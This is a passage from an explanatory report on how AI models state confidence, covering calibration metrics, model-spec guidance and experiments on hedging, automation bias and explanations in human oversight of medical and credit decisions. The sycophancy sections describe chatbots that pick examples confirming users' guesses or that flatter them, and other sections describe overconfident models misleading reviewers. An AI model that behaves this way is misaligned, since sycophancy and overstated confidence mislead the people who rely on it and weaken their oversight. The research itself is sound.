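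OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes. From best to worst, they are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking seems sensible, but it doesn't determine when a model should hedge. Suppose the outcomes score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. A confident answer then has the best expected score when the model is more than 50% likely to be right, and no answer is best below 50%, so there is never a reason to hedge. If a confident wrong answer instead scores −6, hedging is best between 50% and 87.5%, which includes the pneumonia case. When to hedge therefore depends on how much worse a confident error is than a hedged one, which will differ between a hospital and a trivia game.

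OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and again in August 2026, when it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Its summaries of the updates don't mention any change to the default on percentages.

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on its own document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes its role in that training as crucial. *Model Integrity and Character*, an essay about the document, quotes its description of honesty, which says Claude tries to have "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning". This description emphasizes the fit between confidence and evidence, while OpenAI's guideline puts more weight on whether the user would act differently. Neither passage limits how far a model's confidence may depart from its results.

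These documents describe aims. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect the aims in its own document, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) announced tests to measure how well they do. A hospital still has to examine a product's outputs to learn how certain they sound and how often they are right.

### Scoring stated confidence

The most common measure of calibration, the match between stated confidence and results, is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, an evaluator sorts the outputs into groups, or bins, by stated confidence. For each bin, the evaluator takes the gap between the average stated confidence and the share of outputs that were right, then averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

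$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|$$

Here *n* is the total number of outputs, *n*ᵦ is the number in bin *b*, and the two terms between the bars are that bin's average stated confidence and its share of right answers. A perfect score is zero.

The Brier score doesn't need bins. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability, *p*, and the result, *y*, which is 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong:

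$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. If a system states confidence *p* in an output whose true chance of being right is *q*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). This is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so a system can't improve its expected score by exaggerating or understating its confidence. The second term remains even when the system states the true chance exactly, and it is largest when *q* is 0.5. A Brier score therefore reflects the difficulty of the questions and the system's ability as well as its calibration.

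Suppose a system produces 100 outputs, each with one of two confidence levels:

| Stated confidence | Outputs | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 | 9 | 85% |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 14 | 65% |

The system is overconfident by 10 percentage points in the first row and underconfident by 5 in the second, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. For the Brier score, the squared difference at 95% confidence is 0.0025 for each right answer and 0.9025 for each wrong one. At 60%, it is 0.16 for each right answer and 0.36 for each wrong one. These add up to 17.45 across the 100 answers, so the score is 0.1745. Nearly half of that total comes from the nine wrong answers at 95%.

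A reviewer has time to check 40 of these 100 outputs and recognises every error she checks. If she checks the 40 that the system states with 60% confidence, she finds 14 of the 23 errors. If she picks 40 at random, she finds 9.2 on average. She also finds 9.2 on average if the system writes all 100 as flat assertions, because she then has no stated confidence to guide her choice.

To get this advantage, she needs the system to give wrong outputs lower confidence than right ones, and calibration alone doesn't ensure that. A system that attached "77%" to all 100 outputs would be perfectly calibrated, since 77 of them are right, but the figure would not help her choose. A common measure of how well confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right output has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as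 half. It is 0.5 for the system that always states 77% and about 0.64 for the system in the table.

Calibration still affects when she stops. If she trusts the 95% figure, she expects three errors among the 60 outputs she hasn't checked, which may seem tolerable, but there are nine. A vendor could correct this by relabelling the 95% outputs as 85% and the 60% outputs as 65%, a simple form of recalibration. She would find the same 14 errors but have a better idea of how many remained. The correction would hold only as long as new cases resembled those the vendor used to calculate it.

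ECE has weaknesses as a legal standard. It depends on how the evaluator bins the outputs. If all 100 go in a single bin, the average stated confidence is 81% and the share right is 77%, so the ECE halves to 0.04 because overconfidence in one group partly offsets underconfidence in the other. Chance can also create a gap between stated confidence and accuracy. If the 95% outputs really were right 95% of the time, the system would make nine or more errors in 60 only about three times in 1,000, so its overconfidence there is probably real. But if the 60% figure were accurate, getting 26 right out of 40 would not be unusual.

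### When the confidence is in the words

Neither formula can score the word "likely" until someone assigns it a probability. Suppose a system describes 100 diagnoses as likely and 70 are right. A physician who takes "likely" to mean 60% will find the system too cautious, and another who takes it to mean 90% will find it badly overconfident. The Brier score is 0.22 on the first reading and 0.25 on the second, although the system's outputs are the same.

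An evaluator could ask a group of physicians what probability each phrase conveys to them and score the system using the average. This would show how the wording misleads the average reader, but an average of 75% might hide answers ranging from 55% to 95%. Context can also change the reading, so "likely" may suggest a different probability for a head cold than for cancer.

The wording may also fail to reflect the model's own estimate. A model might choose pneumonia in 7 out of 10 attempts at the same case and write "The patient has pneumonia" each time. To detect this, an evaluator needs to compare three figures: how often the model gives the same answer, what probability readers infer from its wording, and how often the answer is right. If the model repeats its answer 70% of the time and is right 70% of the time, but readers infer 95%, the wording is at fault. If the model gives the same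 wrong answer every time, better wording can't fix the error, because the model's own estimate is wrong.

Confidence is also harder to measure in long texts, because the position of a qualifier matters. The October 2025 *Model Spec* allows a model that is unsure about a significant part of its response to put a qualifier either beside that part or at the end. A reviewer with ten statements to check can use a qualifier beside the seventh to decide where to start, but she can't do that with a general caution at the end. An evaluator might still count the two versions as equally hedged.

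### How well calibrated are recent models?

The broadest recent comparison is ConfidenceBench, from July 2026. In it, ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google three times each, and asked for a probability with every answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts the models had no way to know, such as the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on a certain day. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

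Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with scores of 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing at 25%. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and nearly always stated a confidence of either about 25% or between 80% and 100%. Newer models were not always better, but within each generation the larger model scored better than the smaller one. A vendor that switches to a smaller model to save money may therefore make both its product's answers and their stated confidence less reliable.

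*ConfidenceBench* treats the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but more accurate models also tend to get lower (better) scores. Claude Opus 4.6, which the paper calls the best calibrated, was underconfident on all four types of question. Underconfidence is usually safer than overconfidence, though it could lead a reviewer to waste time on correct outputs. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and their developers have since released newer ones. The models also had to state their confidence as a number, so the test can't show how certain they would sound in an ordinary paragraph.

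Research mathematics is a harder test. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and to state a probability for each. They excluded 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. The AUROC was 0.714, which means that if we pick one problem the model solved and one it didn't, there is about a 71% chance that it had given the solved one the higher probability. A mathematician who could check only some of the attempts would do better to start with those given the highest probabilities than to choose at random. But the AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so it would be the same if every one were 20 points too high.

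Before an AI agent takes on a whole task, a reviewer may want to know how likely it is to succeed. *Blind Spots* (2026) describes a way to test models' own forecasts of success on computer tasks. The researchers show a model only the task's instructions, ask five times for its probability of success, and compare the average answer with how often the model succeeds over repeated attempts. A bank could use the same method on its memo-writing system if it first decided what counts as a successful memo.

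### Testing whether oversight works

An authority that enforces Article 14 would also have to test the oversight itself. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect the methods to range from simple checklists to experiments on reviewers.

A checklist turns the article into items that an auditor can confirm. Langer and his co-authors suggest checking, for example, whether the reviewer has been made aware of the tendency to trust AI outputs too much and adequately trained on the system's capacities and limitations, and whether there is a stop button. Checklists are cheap and familiar from other product rules. But a company can satisfy every item even if its reviewer misses every error, and the list could grow indefinitely, with items on the reviewer's skills, shift length and so on.

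In an experiment, reviewers would oversee the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed faulty outputs and whether they intervened or overrode decisions when they should have. Researchers could also compare designs. This measures what Article 14 is meant to achieve, but it takes time, money and people with training in psychology or human-computer interaction. The results from one workplace may not apply to another, and it is unclear how often a company should repeat the experiment, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. The experiment may also need many test cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new display raises the share of errors caught from 40% to 60%, researchers would need roughly 100 planted errors for each display, and more if each reviewer judges several of them.

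Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, running an experiment where a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. They also warn that without concrete standards, a company could defend almost any arrangement after the fact as the best possible one.

Their sample checklist would not capture how a system expresses confidence. A hospital could tick all three items whether its system printed "The patient has pneumonia" or "Pneumonia, 70%". An auditor could add an item requiring a confidence score on the screen, but a badly calibrated score would satisfy it.

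An experiment would include the effect of style, because reviewers would see real outputs, but it might not separate that effect from others. If reviewers missed 60% of the planted errors, the cause could be the assured wording, the workload or poor training. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to give similar reviewers the same outputs worded differently. The planted errors would also need to sound as confident as the system's real mistakes. If they sounded more hesitant, reviewers would catch more of them than they would of the real mistakes, and the system would pass too easily. The result would apply only to the wording that reviewers saw, which the developer of the underlying model could change soon afterwards.

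A provider could detect such a change without any reviewers by repeating a calibration test after each update. The test wouldn't show whether reviewers respond sensibly to the confidence they see, but if the confidence had shifted noticeably, the provider would know that its last experiment on reviewers was out of date.

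## Does the way an AI expresses confidence change how people review it?

If a system adds "I'm not sure" to a diagnosis, the physician may catch an error she would otherwise have missed, which reduces overreliance. She may also reject a correct diagnosis, which increases underreliance. Whether her final decisions improve depends on how often each happens. Some experiments measure overreliance, underreliance and the quality of final decisions, but others measure only how much people trust what they read.

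### What people infer from wording and length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can tell from a model's text whether its answer is right. Each of 301 American adults, recruited online, saw 40 questions with an AI's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The questions came from academic tests and a trivia collection, and the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the answers were right 50% to 63% of the time.

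In the first experiment, 122 participants read explanations in the models' usual style. On the academic questions, they overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.6, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, while the models' own probabilities achieved 0.75 to 0.78. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

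The other 179 participants saw explanations that began with a statement such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some explanations were long (typically 64 to 115 words), some were short (24 to 34 words), and some gave only the answer and the statement of confidence. The statement strongly affected how likely people thought the answer was to be right. People also trusted longer explanations more, but were no better at telling which answers were right. A vendor could therefore make a credit memo more convincing by having the model write more.

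Steyvers and his co-authors then looked only at the responses where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. For these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the academic questions were no more accurate. Across all the academic questions, people kept the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they replaced it, their answers were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the AI's answers to the same questions, which suggests that knowing an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if you can't find a better one.

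Small differences in wording can also change how often people rely on an answer. In a trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". Few writers would expect such a large gap between the last two. The figures are rough, since the percentages are all multiples of four, which would fit about 25 judgements per phrase.

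An AI's certainty can also affect how confident people are in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated that confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was highly certain and 5.6 when it wasn't. The difference is small, but a physician who feels sure has less reason to order another test.

The largest recent experiment found a much weaker effect of expressed confidence. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots included a label of high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence suggesting that sources agreed or disagreed. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at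 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62, which is still above the midpoint.

The difference in design probably explains much of the conflict. Steyvers's participants saw 40 answers and could compare "I am sure" with "I am not sure", while Warren's saw only one answer. Warren's participants also had no decision to make, so they had little reason to think hard about the label. Reviewers at work are more like Steyvers's participants because they see many answers and have decisions to make.

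Warren and her co-authors also interviewed eight chatbot users, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the proportion of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. A physician who read "Pneumonia, 70%" that way could check the diagnosis less carefully, even if the number were perfectly calibrated.

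### Hedged answers to medical questions

*I'm Not Sure, But…*, an earlier experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), measured people's decisions as well as their impressions. In September 2023, the researchers gave 404 Americans on a crowdsourcing site eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI, while the others saw answers the researchers had obtained from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four right and four wrong. Everyone could search the web.

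For two of the groups, the researchers replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" in half of the answers with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer stayed the same. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

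| Group | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |

The percentages are estimates from separate statistical models, so the first two columns don't average exactly to the third.

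First-person hedges reduced overreliance and improved final decisions. The improvement with impersonal hedges could have been due to chance. But people did best with no AI, because the AI was right only half the time and the web was a better source. Almost anything that made people search more would therefore have helped. In the group without AI, 93% of answers drew on the participant's own web search, compared with 19% in the group that saw unhedged AI answers.

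This may explain why doubt improved decisions in Kim's experiment but not in the one by Steyvers and colleagues, whose participants had only their own knowledge and the AI's explanation to go on. A physician who can order a scan is more like Kim's participants, while a loan officer with ten minutes and no access to the borrower's accounts is more like Steyvers's.

"I'm not sure" may have worked better than "It's not clear" because it changed where people thought the uncertainty came from. When the researchers later asked people why they thought the AI had expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group mentioned the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed the question or the sources. People who think the topic is the problem have less reason to believe they could do better than the AI.

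The first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. Average willingness was 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges, 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. A vendor that has to include hedges therefore has a commercial reason to choose impersonal ones, even though they are less effective.

### What a hedge costs

Comparing the hedged answers with the unhedged ones suggests that hedging can make people do worse when the AI is right. In the table's group averages, people who saw hedges did as well as the others in these cases, but they saw hedges on only half of their answers.

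In the impersonal group, hedges reduced overreliance by about 15 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, people were correct 48.0% of the time with a hedge and 32.8% without one. Hedges also increased underreliance by about 12 points. When the AI was right, people were correct 83.1% of the time with a hedge and 94.8% without one. First-person hedges struck a better balance, raising accuracy by about 8 points when the AI was wrong and lowering it by 3 or 4 when it was right. These comparisons come from an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error.

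Hedging looked beneficial on balance because half of the AI's answers were wrong. With the impersonal hedge, people make more correct decisions overall only if at least about 43% of the hedged answers are wrong. With the first-person hedge, the threshold is between a quarter and a third.

Suppose a medical system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong, and that physicians respond to impersonal hedges as Kim's participants did. The system could hedge none of them, all of them, or only the 160 to which it assigns the lowest confidence. Suppose 80 of those 160 are wrong.

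| What the system hedges | Wrong recommendations caught | Right recommendations rejected | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33 | 47 | 886 |
| Everything | 48 | 152 | 796 |
| The 160 it is least sure of | 45 | 56 | 889 |

Physicians catch 15 more errors when the AI hedges everything, but they also reject 105 more correct recommendations. With selective hedging, they catch 12 more errors and reject only 9 more correct recommendations.

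Hedging every recommendation does worse than hedging selectively because the hedge then gives no information about the particular patient. If the system hedges selectively, a hedged recommendation has a 50% chance of being wrong, compared with about 2% for an unhedged one.

Counting correct decisions gives every mistake the same weight, which may be wrong in medicine. On these figures, hedging everything does less harm than hedging nothing if missing an error is more than seven times as harmful as rejecting a correct recommendation. Missing a blood clot might well be that much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. Selective hedging is still better than hedging everything unless missing an error is over 30 times as harmful, because when everything is hedged, reviewers catch only about three more errors and reject another 96 correct recommendations.

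The calculation probably exaggerates both the benefits and the harms of hedging every answer. Kim's participants could see that some answers had hedges and others didn't. If every answer has one, people may soon stop reading the hedges.

Marking only part of an answer can still involve the trade-off. Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's output reduced overreliance but made people more likely to reject correct answers.

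### Are numbers better than words?

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, adapted Kim's design to test numerical uncertainty. They recruited 192 Americans who had degrees but didn't work in medicine, and gave each of them eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. Another saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each. The last group saw red shading behind individual words, darker for words the model had given a lower probability.

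None of these displays made people more accurate. People answered 65.7% of questions correctly without any display, about 65% with the diagram or the shading, and 61.7% with the single score. The differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The displays changed people's behaviour, though not always for the better. People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for those shown no uncertainty. More detail about the model's doubts made people more likely to accept its answers, including wrong ones. People agreed with the AI about as often with the diagram as without it, but they checked less. They opened a link in 32% of cases instead of 56%, and searched the web in 25% instead of 34%. The diagram seems to have partly replaced outside evidence, even though all of its scores came from the same model that might be wrong.

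This appears to conflict with Kim's result, possibly because models' scores are often overconfident and the questions were hard, as the researchers point out. They chose not to select answers with good scores because they wanted to reflect how current systems behave. The experiment is therefore better evidence about showing people mediocre scores than about showing them accurate ones.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a benefit like the one Kim found. The researchers chose the number of participants to detect a doubling of the odds of a correct answer. Kim's first-person hedges increased those odds by a factor of only about 1.5, so the researchers could easily have missed an effect of that size. And a phrase such as "I'm not sure" is a fairly direct warning to be careful, while people have to work out for themselves how to respond to a bar that is 40% red.

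### Do professionals respond in the same way?

Physicians know more than online volunteers and usually have more confidence in their own judgement, so they may respond differently. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on spinal scans. When they could see the AI's uncertainty, their trust in its work rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their average review time fell from 45 seconds to 39. These results don't show whether the physicians caught more errors. They could have been faster because the display directed them to the doubtful areas, or because it reassured them.

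Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*) measured how seeing an AI's answers changed physicians' decisions. They gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with passages from guidelines and textbooks. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

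A citation isn't a statement of confidence, but it can make an answer seem just as certain. The results show the same trade-off as the hedges, in reverse:

| | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

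When the citations seemed convincing, the physicians were much better at accepting good advice and much worse at resisting bad advice. But the researchers did not vary the citations. A physician who already found the AI's answer plausible may have been more likely to see support for it in the passages, so the citations may not have caused all of the difference. The figures for wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions.

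*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, another study of dermatologists, found very little reliance on AI. When the dermatologists were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its advice in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). They missed 1,245 chances to correct a mistake and were misled 82 times. Adding hedges to this system would make little sense, since its users already ignored most of its good advice. They might have benefited more from a clear sign of when the system was very likely to be right.

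The two groups of dermatologists differ too much for "professionals rely less on AI" to be a general rule. One likely factor is how sure people are before they see the AI's answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes a small exploratory analysis of 27 people. When their first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer in 82% of cases where they had the least confidence in their own, and in 36% where they had the most. Exam questions about rare skin diseases may leave even an experienced dermatologist unsure.

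### When the AI agrees with the reviewer

Sycophancy also affects confidence, because the AI's agreement makes people surer of what they already think. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with AI help. Overall, the teams missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct AI advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right. But when one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the share of missed chances rose to 64.5%.

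Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how agreement can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Their 557 participants had to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three were even. If a person guesses "even numbers that go up by two" and the chatbot responds with 8-10-12, the person becomes more confident because the sequence fits the guess. But it also fits the true rule, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The sequence 2-8-14 would have shown that the guess was wrong.

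The general argument uses Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change beliefs. Let *h* be a possible rule, *d*₀ the first example and *d*₁ the chatbot's next example. If the chatbot picks *d*₁ to fit whatever rule the person has guessed, and people's guesses follow their initial beliefs, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h\mid d_0,d_1)\right] = p(h\mid d_0)$$

The left side is the average belief in rule *h* after the new example, and the right side is the belief before it. On average, the example doesn't bring people closer to the truth. Each person still becomes more confident because they assume the example is independent evidence, when their own guess produced it.

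In the experiment, people had three rounds with GPT-5.1. With the chatbot's default behaviour, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% when it had to give random sequences of even numbers. Yet people who used the default chatbot gained about as much confidence as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses.

Another group's chatbot had instructions to praise people enthusiastically, but none about which examples to choose. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the default chatbot. This suggests that the main problem was the choice of examples and that flattery added little. An oversight rule that only banned a flattering tone might miss much of the harm.

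Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They studied 1,500 people using 30 tasks, such as dividing money, choosing investments and updating probabilities. People said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or didn't, and then decided. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for people's initial leanings than against them. Even so, it brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a right answer. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

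Still, when the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, it did less to bring people together, though it didn't push them further apart than having no chatbot did. People also found this version less useful and less enjoyable.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot, while Batista and Griffiths compared one with a chatbot that gave unbiased examples. An ordinary chatbot could easily be better than no chatbot and worse than an unbiased one. The tasks also differed. In the number game, people learned only from the examples the chatbot chose, but in the decision tasks it could also supply facts and counterarguments that people had overlooked.

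The choice of comparison also matters in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In its live study, 800 people discussed their actions with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat those actions as either justified or unjustified. As Conlon and Schwardmann point out, people were less willing to repair a conflict after talking to the sycophantic version than after talking to the critical one. But the study had no group without AI, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the sycophancy and how much from the criticism.

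For oversight, the relevant comparison is often with an unbiased system. A bank that has decided to use AI for credit memos wants to know which design catches the most bad loans. If the loan officer tells the system that she likes the borrower before it writes the memo, she may just get more reasons to like the borrower. She would learn more if the system wrote its assessment before she shared her opinion.

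### From short experiments to a rule

The experiments show that wording can change what people do, but not which wording a law should require. Kim and her co-authors advise regulators against blanket requirements on expressing uncertainty, at least until there is more research, and there are several reasons to take that advice seriously.

The most important difference between these experiments and real use is how often the AI was wrong. Kim's and Villavicencio's participants saw wrong answers half the time, and Steyvers's saw them more than a third of the time. Few hospitals would keep a system that made so many errors. People have much less reason to be suspicious of a system that is right 95% of the time, so overreliance on its remaining errors could be worse than in the experiments. But each unnecessary hedge would also do more damage, because the hedged answer would nearly always be correct.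 We can't adjust for this just by changing the percentages in a calculation, because people's response to a hedge may depend on how reliable they think the system is.

GPT-3.5 and the 2023 version of Copilot have long been superseded, but this matters less here because the experiments tested how people respond to certain sentences, and "I'm not sure" still means the same thing. Readers may have changed, however. In Kim's 2023 experiment, people agreed with unhedged AI answers 81% of the time. In Villavicencio's more recent experiment, which used questions from the same source, they agreed 67% of the time, and many said they knew that AI makes mistakes. The two experiments used different interfaces and recruited different people, so the drop is only a hint that readers have become more cautious.

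The use of lay participants is a more serious limitation. They have less knowledge to rely on than physicians do, and nothing happens to them or to a patient if they are wrong. The two studies of dermatologists show that expertise doesn't make the result predictable, so a regulator that wanted evidence about loan officers would have to test loan officers, preferably on real applications with known outcomes.

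The experiments were also short. Kim's took about 20 minutes, Villavicencio's 24, and Batista and Griffiths's just over five. Even *Learning to Trust* (2026), which tested whether people can learn to correct for an overconfident or underconfident AI, typically took nine minutes. Its participants judged whether the AI was right on one trial after another, whereas a physician may not find out for weeks whether a diagnosis was right.

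Over months, people could learn to use a good signal better or to ignore a bad one. If half of all hedged diagnoses are wrong, a physician has good reason to keep checking them. If the system hedges everything and is wrong 10% of the time, she will do nine unnecessary checks for each error she finds, and she may well stop checking. Each of Kim's participants saw only four hedged answers, a number a physician could see in her first hour with a new system.

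## Do awareness, explanations and time to think make reviewers catch more errors?

Oversight rules can mostly leave the wording of AI outputs unregulated because they rely on other remedies. Under Article 14, reviewers should remain aware of automation bias, and under Article 26, they should be competent, trained and free to overrule the system. The FDA wants clinicians to be able to review the basis of a recommendation. In experiments, researchers have given people most of these advantages and then shown them wrong advice.

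### Warnings and training

In the knee-scan study that Bauer cites, *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (2023), Wang, Ding and colleagues gave 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals an unusually thorough warning. They told the clinicians how accurate the AI was, explained its confidence levels, and showed them examples of its right and wrong diagnoses. They also stressed that nobody should rely on it completely, especially when its confidence was low. Each clinician then read 200 scans twice, once with the AI and once without, with a 14-day break between. In the AI round, the screen showed the AI's diagnosis, its confidence and a colour that indicated how certain it was.

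The AI raised clinicians' average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. Across the 8,000 pairs of readings, clinicians corrected 833 of their own mistakes after seeing a correct diagnosis from the AI, but abandoned 132 correct answers after it gave a wrong one. The researchers attribute those 132 errors, which made up 45.5% of errors, to automation bias.

That percentage probably overstates the harm, because clinicians' answers on hard scans varied anyway. In 0.8% of the pairs, they went from wrong to right even though the AI was wrong. With changes in both directions counted, clinicians correctly diagnosed about 77% of the cases the AI got wrong when they worked alone, and about 67% when they could see its diagnosis. Neither the warning nor the confidence display prevented this 10-point loss. Clinicians did worse with the AI than without it even in a range where the screen showed a confidence of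 only 25%.

The researchers later interviewed 20 of the clinicians. They knew that the AI made mistakes, but all of them denied that it had misled them. This is a problem for a legal duty based on awareness, since a person can accept that automation bias exists and still not notice it in their own work. The study had no unwarned group, so the warning may have prevented some errors, but many remained.

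Longer training may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% did. Half of the physicians had access to error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

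Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received recommendations with errors in half of the cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If both groups did equally well on the cases without errors, the second group lost about 28 points on the cases with errors.

Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so we can't tell whether untrained physicians would have done even worse. But the course taught the skill that the flawed cases required, and the physicians were free to ignore ChatGPT. This result doesn't support hospitals treating a completion certificate as proof of competent oversight.

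### Explanations

An explanation should help in a way that a general warning can't, because it is about the particular case. If a system shows that it diagnosed pneumonia because of something irrelevant, a physician has a specific reason to reject the diagnosis.

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this idea with doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models that made the predictions.

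With a standard model and explanations, clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline. With a biased model, it fell by 11.3 points. Explanations did not reverse the drop, even though, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they openly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

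An explanation can protect a reader from a model's error only if she looks at it, understands what the highlighting means, realises that the highlighted feature is irrelevant and then trusts her own judgement over the model's. Even when an explanation is sensible, a physician may learn that the model looked at the right part of the lung without learning how often it is wrong about such patients. Gitau (2026) argues in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that explanations can't compensate for a model that misrepresents its own uncertainty.

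Explanations haven't added much when the AI is sound, either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they could also see which parts of the image had influenced it. The 0.8-point gain from adding the explanation could have been due to chance. The review rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias, so there is little good evidence either way.

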